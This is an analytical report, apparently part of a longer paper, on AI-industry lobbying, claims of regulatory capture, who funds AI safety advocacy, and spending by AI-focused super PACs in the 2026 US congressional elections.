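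The researchers used a language model to extract every source cited in the comments, then compared groups, controlling for comment length. They estimate that a business comment of typical length cites about four sources. At the same length, civil society comments cite 2.3 times as many and university comments 2.4 times as many. Universities cite about eight times as many research articles as businesses do.

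Businesses relied mostly on websites as sources in their comments. This is surprising in light of the theory of information capture, in which an industry overwhelms its regulator with technical material that nobody else has the staff to answer. If AI companies were doing this through comments, their comments should cite a lot of research. Tran and colleagues found little support for the idea that comments alone give industry control of the evidence. The companies' trade associations cited legal sources at more than three times the businesses' rate, which may reflect a division of labour.

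Tran and colleagues also expected businesses to cite their own work more than other groups do, as food companies did in an earlier study of public health policy. They found no reliable difference between the groups. Of the 38 organisations that produced 55 per cent of self-citations, 13 were civil society groups and 10 were businesses.

Tran and colleagues call civil society groups "honest brokers", meaning that they widen the range of options an official can consider, and call businesses "issue advocates". A count of citations is weak evidence for these labels. A campaign group can cite 20 sources that all support its position, and the researchers did not examine how commenters used their sources. A company might also cite few sources because its most persuasive evidence is its own experience running the models, which outsiders cannot check.

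The study could not measure whether any comment changed a rule, because many of the dockets have not yet produced a rule. In earlier work, Yackee and Yackee found that only business comments influenced the rules they studied. But Tran and colleagues describe a study of 854 federal rules by Alexander Love, in which about two-thirds of agencies' references to comments came with no change to the binding text. Agencies often cite comments that they reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups, partly to protect themselves in court.

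The filtering also affects measures of public participation. The researchers began with 13,698 comments and dropped 10,452 that were shorter than two pages. Individuals had written 8,327 of the dropped comments, about three-fifths of all the comments the agencies received. The researchers had a good reason to drop them, since short comments rarely contain citations, but the finding that business was the largest group applies only to long comments. Among those who submitted comments of any length, individuals far outnumbered companies.

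This fits Olson's theory better than it first appears to, because sending a few paragraphs takes minutes and a campaign can supply the text. People with a visible personal loss were also willing to write. Tran and colleagues reproduce a form letter that was sent in different versions by an animation artist and a small business owner serving the entertainment industry, both of whom said AI was destroying their living. Earlier research suggests that such mass campaigns have little measurable effect on final rules, so many commenters may have less influence than a few lawyers.

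### Witnesses before Congress

Legislators choose the witnesses for hearings, so witness lists show whom they consider worth listening to. Tran and colleagues write that industry has an enormous advantage in congressional testimony, citing Rachel Leach's 2026 study of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee's "Oversight of AI" hearings in 2023 and 2024.

The witness lists are less one-sided than the lobbying figures. At the first three hearings, in 2023, five of the nine witnesses came from companies (OpenAI, Anthropic, IBM, Microsoft and Nvidia). The other four were academics, including Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, two of the best-known scientists warning about catastrophic risk. All the witnesses at a September 2024 hearing were critics who had worked at AI companies or, in one case, sat on OpenAI's board. Nobody at the first three hearings represented a union, a consumer organisation or a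 safety group. Eminent scientists can speak for a diffuse interest in Congress, but they cannot promise a senator votes or threaten to withdraw them.

Company witnesses do not always ask for less regulation. At a Senate hearing in May 2023, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, proposed a federal agency to license the most powerful models. Two years later, he told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for American leadership in AI. A tally of witnesses would count both appearances the same way, despite the difference in his positions.

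Informal contact may matter more. ABC News' *The AI industry uses a light lobbying touch to educate Congress* describes lobbyists who presented themselves as teachers, in part by showing PowerPoint slides. Lawmakers relied on them because think tanks, charities and universities struggled to keep up with the technology. If this account is right, company staff may be explaining AI to the people who write the laws, while the better-sourced comments from universities go to agencies.

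### News stories and expert interviews

Two studies examine regulatory capture directly. In the first, published in 2024, Kevin Wei and three co-authors interviewed 17 experts on AI policy about how capture might happen in the United States. They define capture as industry taking over regulation so that it puts private welfare ahead of public welfare. Fifteen experts mentioned agenda-setting, which means influencing which problems officials take up. Thirteen mentioned advocacy, which includes lobbying, and ten mentioned influence over academic research. The experts worried most that capture would produce no regulation, weak regulation, or regulation that stressed some goals at the expense of others.

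Interviews can reveal methods of influence that no register covers, most clearly agenda-setting. An industry that persuades Congress to spend a year discussing competition with China has influenced policy even if it never mentions a safety bill. But 17 opinions don't measure industry's influence, and people who study AI policy may notice its successes more than its failures.

Birhane and colleagues listed 27 mechanisms of capture in five categories and identified 249 instances of them in 100 news articles, 75 of which were from Reuters. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and evasion of the law, such as contentious readings of copyright and privacy rules. The most frequent accompanying arguments were that regulation stifles innovation, that it is red tape, and that the national interest requires less of it.

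A sample of news stories can show that a method exists and how its users justify it, but not how common it is. Birhane and colleagues state that they did not try to measure how much capture occurs. Their 249 instances cannot be used to calculate a rate, because the study does not count occasions when a company tried to influence a rule and failed, or made no attempt.

News outlets are also more likely to report lawsuits and public disputes than a change to the definition of "model" in a draft rule. If Culpepper is right that business does best on issues the public ignores, the most effective lobbying is the least likely to appear in Reuters. The study's categories are also broad enough to include conduct such as training a model on copyrighted books, which may break the law but does not in itself show influence over a regulator.

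### Access, influence and capture

Records from Washington and Brussels give strong evidence that industry has much more access to policymakers than the public does, both in meetings and in numbers of lobbyists. The Trump administration has gone further by giving some company heads official roles. Issue One reports that Meta's Mark Zuckerberg, Nvidia's Jensen Huang, Oracle's Larry Ellison and the investor Marc Andreessen have seats on the White House's AI advisory council.

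Influence requires more than access, because lobbying must make a policy different from what it would otherwise have been. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic had access but did not get what it wanted. It spent a record sum on lobbying, and its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House, the Treasury and the Commerce Department. In the same quarter, the Commerce Department imposed the export controls that took Anthropic's models offline, although the restrictions might have been harsher or longer without the lobbying.

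Capture is even harder to establish, because Wei and colleagues' definition also requires that the policy put private welfare ahead of the public's. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order that tried to stop states from regulating AI, the kind of policy much of the industry wanted. To call it capture, someone would have to show that he would not have issued the order anyway, out of a general dislike of regulation or a wish to stay ahead of China. They would also have to show that the public is worse off, which people who expect great benefits from faster AI development would dispute. The political scientist Daniel Carpenter has warned against skipping these steps, since a rule that matches an industry's wishes is not by itself proof of capture.

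Lobbying filings, comment counts and meeting logs therefore support the first prediction, about who organises, but they don't show that industry's advantage explains the lack of federal safety law. Researchers could test this better by following one proposal at a time, comparing each draft with what the companies asked for, and checking whether legislators already favoured the changes the companies wanted.

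## How AI safety advocacy gets funded and organised

Safety groups make up only a small part of the AI lobby in Washington, but Olson's theory makes it surprising that they exist at all. Most of the well-funded groups have overcome the free-rider problem by finding patrons. Those that rely on ordinary supporters have very little money.

### Foundations and rich donors

Coefficient Giving, funded mainly by the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, is probably the largest funder of AI safety work. According to its *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), it committed $168 million to this field in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and expects to commit more than $1 billion in 2026.

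These sums are far larger than what technology companies report spending on federal lobbying, but they fund technical research, security and training people to enter the field. The largest grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new organisation for alignment research, which tries to make AI systems do what people intend. US law also limits how much lobbying a charity may do and bars it from supporting candidates. Such grants help campaigners indirectly, by producing experts and evidence that they can present to legislators.

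Coefficient Giving is so large that it has great influence over who speaks for the public. To speed up decisions, it now requires only one person to approve a typical grant besides the employee who investigated it. Its staff also help start organisations they think should exist. A group that disagrees with them about strategy may struggle to find another donor as large.

The foundation has ties to the industry too. Moskovitz was an early investor in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grantmaker, now works at the company. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, reports that allies of the company back organisations that warn about AI's harms. This is a good reason to ask such groups about their funding, but it doesn't show that Anthropic directs them. Moskovitz's foundation was funding AI safety research years before Anthropic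 existed.

A single large gift can leave a group freer than annual grants do. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, the co-creator of the cryptocurrency Ethereum, gave the Future of Life Institute coins worth about $665 million at the time. The institute, which organised the 2023 open letter asking labs to pause, can now campaign for years without having to please a new donor or the public.

### Anthropic and Public First Action

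Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, founded Public First Action to campaign for AI safeguards. It is a 501(c)(4), a type of US non-profit that may lobby without limit, spend part of its money on elections and keep its donors secret. Its best-known donor is Anthropic (2026), which announced a $20 million gift in February and said that "vast resources" had gone to the other side.

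Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) reports that the group received a quarter of its $80 million in the last ten days of June. Anthropic had given $20 million, none of it since February, so about $60 million must have come from other donors, most of whom the public cannot identify. Anthropic gave another $20 million in July, so it may have supplied up to 40 per cent of the total by then.

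In July, Anthropic (2026) stated that Public First Action could not use either gift to influence the election of any candidate for federal, state or local office. Many news outlets had assumed that the first gift could be used this way. According to Transformer's *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections*, neither the company nor the group corrected them until Transformer asked about the legal limits on political giving by government contractors. Transformer suggested that Public First Action might be "a paper tiger", and thought the mistake had helped the group because politicians believed it had more money for elections than it did.

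Restricted donations can still increase a group's election spending. Lawyers usually read the tax rules as requiring a 501(c)(4) to spend less than half its money on electing or defeating candidates. Suppose other donors give a group $40 million without restrictions. The group could spend just under $20 million of that on elections. If Anthropic added $40 million for public education, the group could spend nearly all of the other donors' $40 million on elections, so Anthropic's money could double the election budget without paying for any campaign advertisements. Transformer warns, however, that the group may have to stay well below the usual limit.

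Education can also come close to campaigning. Public First Action ran an advertisement that praised a New Jersey congressman, Josh Gottheimer, and asked viewers to call and urge him to "stand strong for AI safeguards". The advertisement did not tell viewers how to vote, so it may not count as election spending. The group also planned to spend $15 million on winning over conservatives (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *AI watchdog Public First Action launches $15 million conservative AI project*).

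In February, Anthropic listed the policies that it and Public First Action both support. The list includes transparency about frontier models, controls on chip exports, and targeted rules on AI-enabled biological weapons and cyberattacks, but not a halt to training. Nobody has shown that Anthropic's money kept a halt off the list, and Public First Action's founders may never have wanted one, but Anthropic would have been an awkward funder for a group that did.

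The gifts also make the two sides' budgets hard to compare. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) counts Anthropic among the "Big AI" companies and investors that had given more than $180 million to industry-affiliated political groups. If that total includes Anthropic's $40 million, counting that money on the safety side would reduce the industry's total to about $140 million. The larger total is more useful for measuring AI companies' political power, and the smaller one for predicting whether safety laws will pass.

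### Employees of AI companies

Anthropic's employees can give their own money to recipients that the company's corporate gifts cannot go to. Chief executive Dario Amodei gave $1 million in May to Public First, a super PAC allied with Public First Action, according to the Washington Examiner's *Anthropic CEO donated $1 million to AI regulation super PAC* (2026). Amodei and five employees together gave more than $2.2 million, according to a Bloomberg count reported in InternetUA's *Anthropic та OpenAI інвестують майже $30 млн у виборчий процес у США* (2026). Beale's *Anthropic Employees Donate Over $64,000 To Massachusetts State Campaigns* (2026) found that staff also gave to state politicians while Massachusetts lawmakers were considering AI safety rules.

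Donors are more likely to make such gifts out of altruism than for their own safety, and AI researchers have unusually strong views about the danger and unusually high pay. A rival's spending can also prompt donations, as Baumgartner's lobbying study would suggest. Michael Cohen, an AI researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, who gave $500,000, told Transformer that Leading the Future, the main industry super PAC, was a particular motive for his gift.

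Many of Anthropic's staff also have a financial interest in the outcome, because they own shares in the company. A strict law could lower the value of those shares, or raise it by slowing competitors. Legislators can't easily tell which motive lies behind a gift, and secrecy about donors makes this harder. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* found that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from anonymous donors to its super PACs, although it listed transparency first among its policy aims. By contrast, Leading the Future disclosed all its donors.

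### Unions

Unions don't have to persuade anyone to pay for AI safety because, as Olson observed, their lobbying is a by-product of their other work. The American Federation of Teachers (AFT), for example, has about 1.8 million members. *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026) reports that the AFT and a professors' union, the American Association of University Professors, help fund Guardrails Alliance, a super PAC that also takes money from AI company employees.

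The AFT also signed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), a call to keep humans in charge of AI. So did the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO (the main US union federation), Christian and family groups, the Future of Life Institute and PauseAI. Unions have members in nearly every congressional district who may vote on the issue, which few foundations can offer.

Union leaders answer to members who worry mainly about their work. An actors' union may fight hardest over digital copies of performers, and a teachers' union over chatbots in classrooms. If a legislature offered either union its main demand in return for giving up its support for compulsory tests of frontier models, the union's leaders would have good reason to accept.

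### Mass campaigns

PauseAI, which wants a halt to the training of the most powerful models, comes closest to what Olson thought would fail, a campaign by ordinary people for something that would benefit everyone. Its finances fit his prediction well. Its board members are unpaid, and in one appeal it sought €21,000 to give at least ten volunteers €175 a month throughout 2026.

Joseph Miller, the director of PauseAI UK, says the British branch costs about £100,000 a year to run. The international organisation had paid all of this but could do so only until the end of June 2026, after which the branch had to find its own donors. A reader of *One year of PauseAI UK* asked whether this meant the branch had a month to raise £25,000. Anthropic's July gift to Public First Action was roughly 150 times PauseAI UK's annual costs.

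Gates (2026), in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers*, argues that grassroots groups may be the most underfunded part of AI safety, and that groups used to scarcity stop attempting anything ambitious. Gates founded one such group and so is not neutral, but the funding gap is clear. This gap also qualifies Oliver and Marwell's optimism about patrons. A few rich donors can pay for a movement, but they choose which kind, and so far they have preferred research institutes and professional campaigners to protest marches.

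PauseAI's small budget leaves it free to make demands that would be awkward for a group that takes donations from an AI company. It plans to ally with artists, parents, climate activists and unions, who are more numerous but have different priorities.

### Bootleggers and Baptists

When AI company money funds sincere campaigners, it creates the kind of alliance that the "Bootlegger and Baptist" theory warns about. The R Street Institute bases its version of the argument on competition in the market for AI models. It says the lead has moved among five or six companies, with ten more close behind, while quality-adjusted prices have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023. Large companies would like relief from this pressure, and costly rules could provide it by hurting smaller rivals more.

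R Street uses Olson's theory to argue against safety regulation, with future competitors as the unorganised group that loses. They are hard to organise because many are entrepreneurs who haven't yet started a company. Safety advocates may unknowingly help the companies that gain from regulation, and some of those companies may share the advocates' fears.

The first of two good replies is that a law can exempt small firms. A rule that costs each company $10 million a year would take a fifth of the revenue of a firm with $50 million in annual revenue, but that firm would pay nothing if the rule applied only to companies with more than $500 million. Anthropic says it wants transparency rules to cover only the developers of the most powerful models, and California's 2025 law on frontier AI puts its heaviest duties only on companies above that $500 million threshold.

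The second reply is that many of the supposed bootleggers have fought the rules. OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train. Their opposition suggests they did not expect the bill to protect them from small competitors. Dean Ball, who is wary of government regulators, observes in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* that technology companies have rarely lobbied in recent decades for rules to keep competitors out.

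High costs already keep most start-ups away from the frontier. In *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Vipra and Korinek (2023) argue that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly because they are very expensive to train and comparatively cheap to run. If they are right, safety tests add little to an existing barrier. R Street instead describes a crowded, changing market. The two accounts may describe different parts of the industry, since Vipra and Korinek expect strong competition among less advanced models.

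Exemptions can cover fewer firms over time, though. Ball points out that a threshold set at today's frontier will catch smaller firms as the technology spreads. If the price of computing halves every two years, an amount of computing that costs $100 million now will cost $25 million in four years, and a law with that threshold will cover many more developers. A threshold based on a company's revenue avoids this problem, and Ball favours regulating companies rather than individual models.

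The suspicion is strongest for two of Anthropic's proposals. In July the company also asked for tighter controls on chip exports and for action against distillation, in which a rival trains a model on the outputs of a better one. Both have a national-security case, but they would also hold back Anthropic's competitors. Anthropic also supports independent evaluation, civil penalties and a government power to block dangerous models, which would impose heavy burdens on Anthropic itself. A legislator who worries about companies seeking rules that benefit them could adopt these measures and look harder at the proposals on chip exports and distillation.

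Ball also worries that AI companies would not be the only ones trying to capture a central AI regulator. Lawyers, doctors, teachers, banks and media companies all stand to lose business to AI. A single agency with power over frontier models would give them one place to lobby for delays, or for rules such as requiring a licensed professional to check an AI system's advice. If they succeeded, the public could lose useful services without becoming safer. The danger is greatest for an agency with broad powers, since one that could act only on catastrophic risks would have less to offer these groups.

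Ball and R Street both prefer private oversight. R Street wants competing private bodies to set standards and cites credit-rating agencies as a model. This is an unfortunate example, because before the 2008 financial crisis banks paid the agencies to rate their bonds, which gave the agencies a reason to be generous. Ball's proposal guards against this problem better, since government would authorise and supervise the private bodies. Companies that joined would be shielded from some lawsuits.

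### Safety work as a shield against regulation

Yew and Judge (2025) argue in *Anti-Regulatory AI* that companies use safety research and safety promises to avoid binding rules. Their main example is evaluations, the tests that developers run to find out whether a model can do something dangerous. Companies say these tests are rigorous enough to support voluntary commitments to add protections once a model reaches a certain level of ability, but they also say the science is too young for strict laws. During the debate over SB 1047, Anthropic called this immaturity "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early".

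Google, Microsoft, Anthropic and OpenAI help finance the AI Safety Fund, which gives grants to independent researchers who study AI evaluations. This research makes the evaluations more credible, which strengthens the case for relying on voluntary commitments. Yew and Judge compare this to backburning, in which firefighters burn a strip of land so that a larger fire cannot cross it.

AI companies have also sought regulatory exemptions for open-source models, which anyone can download and modify. Google argued that the EU's AI law should not cover open-source software, and the final law exempted much of it. In California, the AI Alliance, a group of companies and non-profits, sought open-source exceptions throughout SB 1047.

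Yew and Judge's evidence mostly concerns what companies said, and they do not say that the safety techniques fail. Google got the EU exemption it had asked for, but legislators may have had their own reasons for granting it. Anthropic's position has also changed, and by July 2026 it was calling transparency "insufficient" and asking for governments to have the power to block models. A company that only wanted to keep regulation voluntary would not ask for that, although it risks little by asking until a bill is close to passing.

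The two criticisms can't both describe the same law, because R Street fears that talk of safety will lead to too many binding rules, while Yew and Judge fear that it will lead to too few. Both can be right about different companies, or about the same company at different times. Anthropic's record on SB 1047 shows how hard it can be to tell which criticism applies, because a company could ask for a less prescriptive bill either to escape the rules or to make them work.

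### A divided coalition

People who want stricter AI rules disagree about what the rules are for. Gage divides AI politics into six factions. The "AI Safety" faction fears catastrophe and wants binding, bipartisan rules on frontier labs. The "AI Populists", who include the unions' allies at Guardrails Alliance, think the problem is who controls the technology, and want to make the industry's political money toxic. That aim is awkward for a movement that takes tens of millions of dollars from Anthropic, and for Guardrails Alliance, which itself has donors at AI companies.

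Transformer's *AI populism's safety problem* describes catastrophic risk as a "very junior partner" in this coalition. Its example is a bill from Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, which would ban new data centres until Congress passes laws to make AI safe, share its profits and keep it from raising electricity prices. Sanders spoke at length about human extinction when announcing the bill, but Ocasio-Cortez did not. The writer Anton Leicht expects environmental and labour groups to prevail over safety advocates whenever their aims conflict, because they have more members and stronger lobbies.

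Other splits concern money and tactics. An adviser to Sanders accused established safety groups of "coziness" with AI development. Some child-safety groups left a coalition when they learned that OpenAI was funding it. These disputes take up time and erode trust, and they let companies satisfy one faction and ignore the rest. For example, better parental controls or cheaper electricity would please many voters without making a frontier model any less dangerous.

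The coalition is still useful to people who worry about catastrophe, especially for resisting preemption. Parents, unions, opponents of data centres and safety advocates can all lose from preemption, so each has a reason to oppose it even if they agree on nothing else. Some conservatives oppose it too. Angela Paxton, a Republican state senator in Texas, has argued that states must keep the power to pass their own AI laws.

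Passing a law on catastrophic risk is harder because only one faction makes it a priority. The others may accept compulsory model tests as part of a larger bill, but they are likely to give up the tests first in a negotiation. Congress could also make preemption part of such a deal by offering strong protection for children in return for ending state rules on frontier models. Child-safety groups would then have to choose between their own main goal and that of their allies.

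## Campaign spending and votes in the 2026 US elections

The companies and campaigners who lobby Congress over AI also spent money on congressional elections. In the 2026 midterms, super PACs concerned with AI spent more than $70 million on House and Senate races. By one count, about three-fifths of that money came from groups that want stricter rules. If industry organises far more than the public does, most of it should have come from industry.

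### The networks and their donors

Leading the Future, the main industry network, launched in August 2025. It supports light regulation and a single federal law in place of state laws. Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, part of the writer Molly White's spending tracker, shows the network reported raising $80.8 million. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave $25 million each, and Greg and Anna Brockman gave $25 million between them, so four people supplied more than 90% of the money. The network's super PAC Think Big works in Democratic races, and its super PAC American Mission works in Republican ones. A third, Building the Future, began advertising in October for candidates who support data centres.

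The network's own figure is much higher. In April it announced that it and its affiliates had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026). That total may have included pledges that donors never paid. One affiliate, the non-profit Build American AI, keeps its donors secret. Greg Brockman withdrew a planned second gift of $25 million, partly because OpenAI staff objected, according to Curi's *AI safety money floods into political races* (2026).

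Public First was founded a few months later to counter Leading the Future. Like that group, it has one arm for Democrats, Jobs and Democracy, and one for Republicans, Defending Our Values. It wants binding rules for frontier labs and hopes both parties will support them. Citation Needed's *Public First* lists $3.2 million from Anthropic's employees, including $999,900 from one member of its technical staff. Anthropic itself gave much more to the affiliated non-profit, on condition that the money not be used to influence elections.

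Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together mostly try to defeat candidates. Guardrails Alliance, the super PAC backed by tech workers and teachers' unions, and its affiliated non-profit had raised $11.7 million by mid-October. The super PAC wants candidates to lose more votes than they gain from AI companies' money. Tomorrow Together, which has a similar approach, counts among its leaders Rob Flaherty, who worked on Kamala Harris's 2024 presidential campaign. Gage lists Democratic Party donors among the backers of this wing of AI politics.

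### Punishing one candidate to warn the rest

Leading the Future copied its strategy from Fairshake, a network of super PACs funded mainly by the cryptocurrency companies Coinbase and Ripple and by Andreessen Horowitz. The two networks share a strategist and a major donor. According to *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026), Fairshake builds up a huge fund, uses it to punish candidates who favour strict regulation, and gives money to friendly candidates in both parties. Its advertisements typically don't mention cryptocurrency, according to Citation Needed's *Networks*. Fairshake took credit when Sherrod Brown, an Ohio Democrat, lost his Senate seat in 2024.

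The AI networks' advertisements also left voters with little idea of what the donors wanted. *Inside the Secretive World of Campaign Ads Funded by AI Super PACs* (Koltai 2026) examined more than 300 online video campaigns. Leading the Future supported both Ben McAdams, a Utah Democrat whom one advertisement praised for having "fought back against MAGA", and Chris Gober, a Texas Republican whom another called a "MAGA warrior". Such advertising can help a candidate win without persuading anyone that AI needs less regulation. The donors' message about AI is meant for other politicians, who know who paid for the advertisements.

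A threat of campaign spending costs little because it can influence many politicians who never become targets. If a network has $32 million and an attack costs $8 million, it can attack four candidates. If eight legislators support a strict AI bill, each has a 50 per cent chance of becoming a target. If 80 support it, the chance is 5 per cent. If an attack lowers a candidate's chance of winning by 20 percentage points, supporting the bill lowers each legislator's chance by an average of 10 points in the first case and one point in the second. The threat therefore works best while a cause has few supporters, which gives an industry a reason to attack a supporter early as a warning to others.

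The strategy depends on other politicians believing that the money caused the defeat. It is also less effective if a rival network will pay to defend anyone who is attacked, as Public First offered to do.

### New York's 12th District

Leading the Future chose to attack Alex Bores, a New York State Assembly member who co-authored the state's RAISE Act on frontier AI and was running for Congress in Manhattan. The network eventually spent more than $8.1 million against Bores, the only candidate it spent money opposing in the 2026 elections.

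Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* shows that Think Big began spending against Bores more than six months before the vote, with a purchase of $118,350 on 10 December 2025. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic-Backed Group Jumps Into New York Congressional Race* (2026) reports that Public First's Democratic arm entered the race in February with about $450,000. The tracker's entries through the end of March total about $2.4 million against Bores and less than $500,000 in support of him.

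Public First then overtook its rival. It had spent about $15 million on Bores by the primary on 23 June, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026). Citation Needed's *Recent expenditures* also lists spending by smaller groups, including $285,000 from Guardrails Alliance in the last week and $85,000 from You Can Push Back, which is backed by Ripple's co-founder Chris Larsen. Ripple is one of Fairshake's main donors, so cryptocurrency money was helping a candidate targeted by a strategy that the cryptocurrency industry had developed.

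The figure of $15 million may be somewhat high. Citation Needed credits Public First with $13.2 million, and Sledge's total of $21.3 million for both networks implies about the same amount. Repeated entries could explain part of the difference, since the list of recent expenditures includes six digital advertising purchases of $294,142 each between 15 and 17 June. All six could be real, but if three were duplicates, the total would fall by about $900,000.

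Bores came second to Micah Lasher, another Democratic Assembly member who also campaigned on AI safety. Fortune (2026) reports that Lasher had been the favourite and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York. Together with the $8.1 million of attacks on Bores, this brought spending that favoured Lasher to about $18 million, compared with $15 million for Bores. The result therefore doesn't show that Leading the Future's money decided the race or that voters rejected Public First's policies.

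The defeat was a poor warning to other politicians for the same reasons, though The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* reports a suspicion that the industry wanted to make "an early and brutal example" of an opponent. A politician in another state would have seen a safety candidate receive nearly twice as much as the industry spent on attacks, and then lose to someone with similar views on AI. Bores said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI" (Bot Mutiny, *Leading the Future AI Super PAC*, 2026), and it had certainly made a contest for one House seat into national news.

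The campaign also drew donors to the other side. Jacob Eliosoff, who runs a cryptocurrency fund, told Curi that he began giving after seeing Leading the Future's early fundraising and its work for candidates. He feared that politicians would stay silent about AI to avoid a "very deep-pocketed and ruthless" opponent.

### Winning where nobody could lose

Leading the Future did much better in the other primaries. By CNBC's count, 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed won, one lost and two had not yet faced voters. But a group can get such a record by backing candidates who would win anyway. Transformer's *What the first AI elections tell us* points out that two of the network's early winners in Texas, Gober and Jessica Steinmann, won more than half the vote and avoided a run-off, so their races were never close. The network had spent about $1.26 million on them. The candidate who lost, Jesse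 Jackson Jr. in Illinois, had received $1.4 million.

Fairshake's results show that a win rate can be misleading. In 2026 it claimed that its side had won 86 of 93 races, or about 92 per cent. White (2026), in *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*, separated the races by how close they were expected to be. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 competitive races. About half of its $154.5 million went to losing campaigns.

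Donors may still gain influence by spending on a candidate who was already expected to win, because a new member of Congress may remember who helped and expect the same help next time. This spending is closer to lobbying than to an attempt to change who wins, so election results can't show whether it worked. Researchers would have to find out how the winners vote on AI, and whether they would have voted that way without the money.

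### The general election

After the Bores race, Leading the Future became more cautious. By 26 October it had spent $7.4 million on the general election and still had $34 million. Sledge calculated that only 5 per cent of the AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Campaign-finance and industry observers told Sledge that the groups had realised how unpopular AI had become, especially because of data centres and the threat to jobs. If they are right, public opinion deterred the industry from spending, which is the opposite of what Fairshake's model was meant to do.

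Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general election. Most of the races it spent on were in safe seats, but nearly half the money went to one competitive contest, the Senate race in South Carolina. Two of its super PACs spent $4.8 million there on the Republican, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, the Democrat who called her "Data Center Darline", won the seat.

The table gives the main results reported by Gage.

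| Network | Winners | Losers |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (candidates it backed) | Moskowitz in Florida, and others in safe seats | Graham in South Carolina, Flint in Montana, Buckhout in North Carolina |
| Public First (candidates it backed) | Democrats Rutinel, Poindexter, Brooks and Wiener; Republican Ricketts | Republicans De La Cruz, Marques, Singer and Mealer |
| Guardrails Alliance (candidates it opposed) | None | Republicans Husted, Flint, Feely and Buckhout; Democrat Gomez |
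| Tomorrow Together (candidates it opposed) | None | Republicans Husted, Marshall, Ciscomani, Barrett, Van Orden and Bresnahan |

By Gage's count, Leading the Future lost all three of its competitive races. *Guardrails Alliance launches push against AI-backed candidates* (Curi, 2026) reports that the network had also backed Jay Feely and Jimmy Gomez. Both lost. Alliance for a Better Future, a separate group that supports AI development, spent about $2 million on three Republican Senate candidates in Maine, Michigan and Iowa, who also lost.

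The industry's apparent rout came as Republicans were losing across the country. Friedman (2026) reports in *What the shockingly large Democratic election sweep means for the tech world* that Democrats gained at least seven Senate seats, and that NBC projected they would hold at least 258 House seats, their largest total since 1993. Any group that backed Republicans in close races was likely to do badly, whatever its position on AI.

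Public First's results most clearly suggest that party mattered far more than a candidate's position on AI. Of the nine candidates in the table that it supported, all four Democrats won and four of the five Republicans lost. In Florida's 25th District, the two main networks backed opposing candidates, and Leading the Future's Democrat beat Public First's Republican. The only Republican in the table who won with Public First's support, Senator Pete Ricketts of Nebraska, also benefited from almost $13.5 million that Fairshake spent against his opponent.

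Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together can claim that all 11 of their targets lost. Those targets were ten people, because both groups targeted Jon Husted, the Ohio senator whom Brown defeated. Nine were Republicans, and Guardrails Alliance announced its first general-election targets only four weeks before the vote, when it was fairly clear which candidates were in trouble. The ten defeats were also not independent. If each candidate had a separate 50 per cent chance of losing, the chance of all ten losing would be about 1 in 1,000. But if there was a 20 per cent chance of a wave strong enough to defeat them all, the groups had at least a 20 per cent chance of a perfect record without changing any votes.

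A Democratic wave doesn't explain why Gomez, a sitting Democrat, lost to Angela Gonzales-Torres, a democratic socialist. Guardrails Alliance may have made a difference, but voters who wanted a more left-wing representative had plenty of other reasons to choose Gonzales-Torres, and we can't tell from one race how much AI mattered. Some Democrats warned that attacking their party's candidates could help elect Republicans less willing to regulate AI.

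Other rich donors also did badly that night. Gioino (2026) reports in *This might just be the biggest defeat for big money in politics* that the candidate Elon Musk backed in Texas lost, and that the billionaires Vivek Ramaswamy and Rick Jackson lost their own races. Voters may have been voting against AI money, all billionaires' money, or simply the president's party.

### How much each side spent

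Estimates of total spending differ, partly because they cover different things and dates. Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026) reports that the research group OpenSecrets counted $43.3 million by 22 June. One of the later figures in the table, from White's *A crypto and AI money guide to election night* (2026), is $250 million for AI and cryptocurrency groups combined. Cryptocurrency accounted for $170.5 million of that, leaving about $79 million for AI.

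| Source | Date in 2026 | What the figure covers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curi | 14 October | Safety groups and individual donors only | $48 million |
| Sledge | 29 October | Leading the Future and Public First, primaries only | $50.7 million |
| White | 3 November | AI super PACs in 68 House and Senate seats | $79 million |
| Gage, from Transformer's tracker | 6 November | AI-focused super PACs' spending for or against candidates | $72.3 million |

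Only the last count divides the whole total between the two sides, with $27.9 million from industry's groups and $44.4 million from groups that favour regulation. It covers a hand-picked list of committees with known ties to AI, according to Transformer's *About This Tracker*, so its coverage depends on judgement. Curi's figure for the side that favours regulation is earlier but higher because it includes donations from individuals such as AI researchers.

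Transformer's figure for the industry side looks too low. Citation Needed attributes $37.6 million to Leading the Future alone, and the other figures support this. Sledge reports $50.7 million for the primaries. Subtracting the $23.3 million that Citation Needed attributes to Public First leaves at least $27 million for Leading the Future, and adding about $10 million for the general election gives about $37 million. Some of the gap comes from South Carolina, where Transformer recorded $3.2 million for Graham and Citation Needed recorded $5.2 million.

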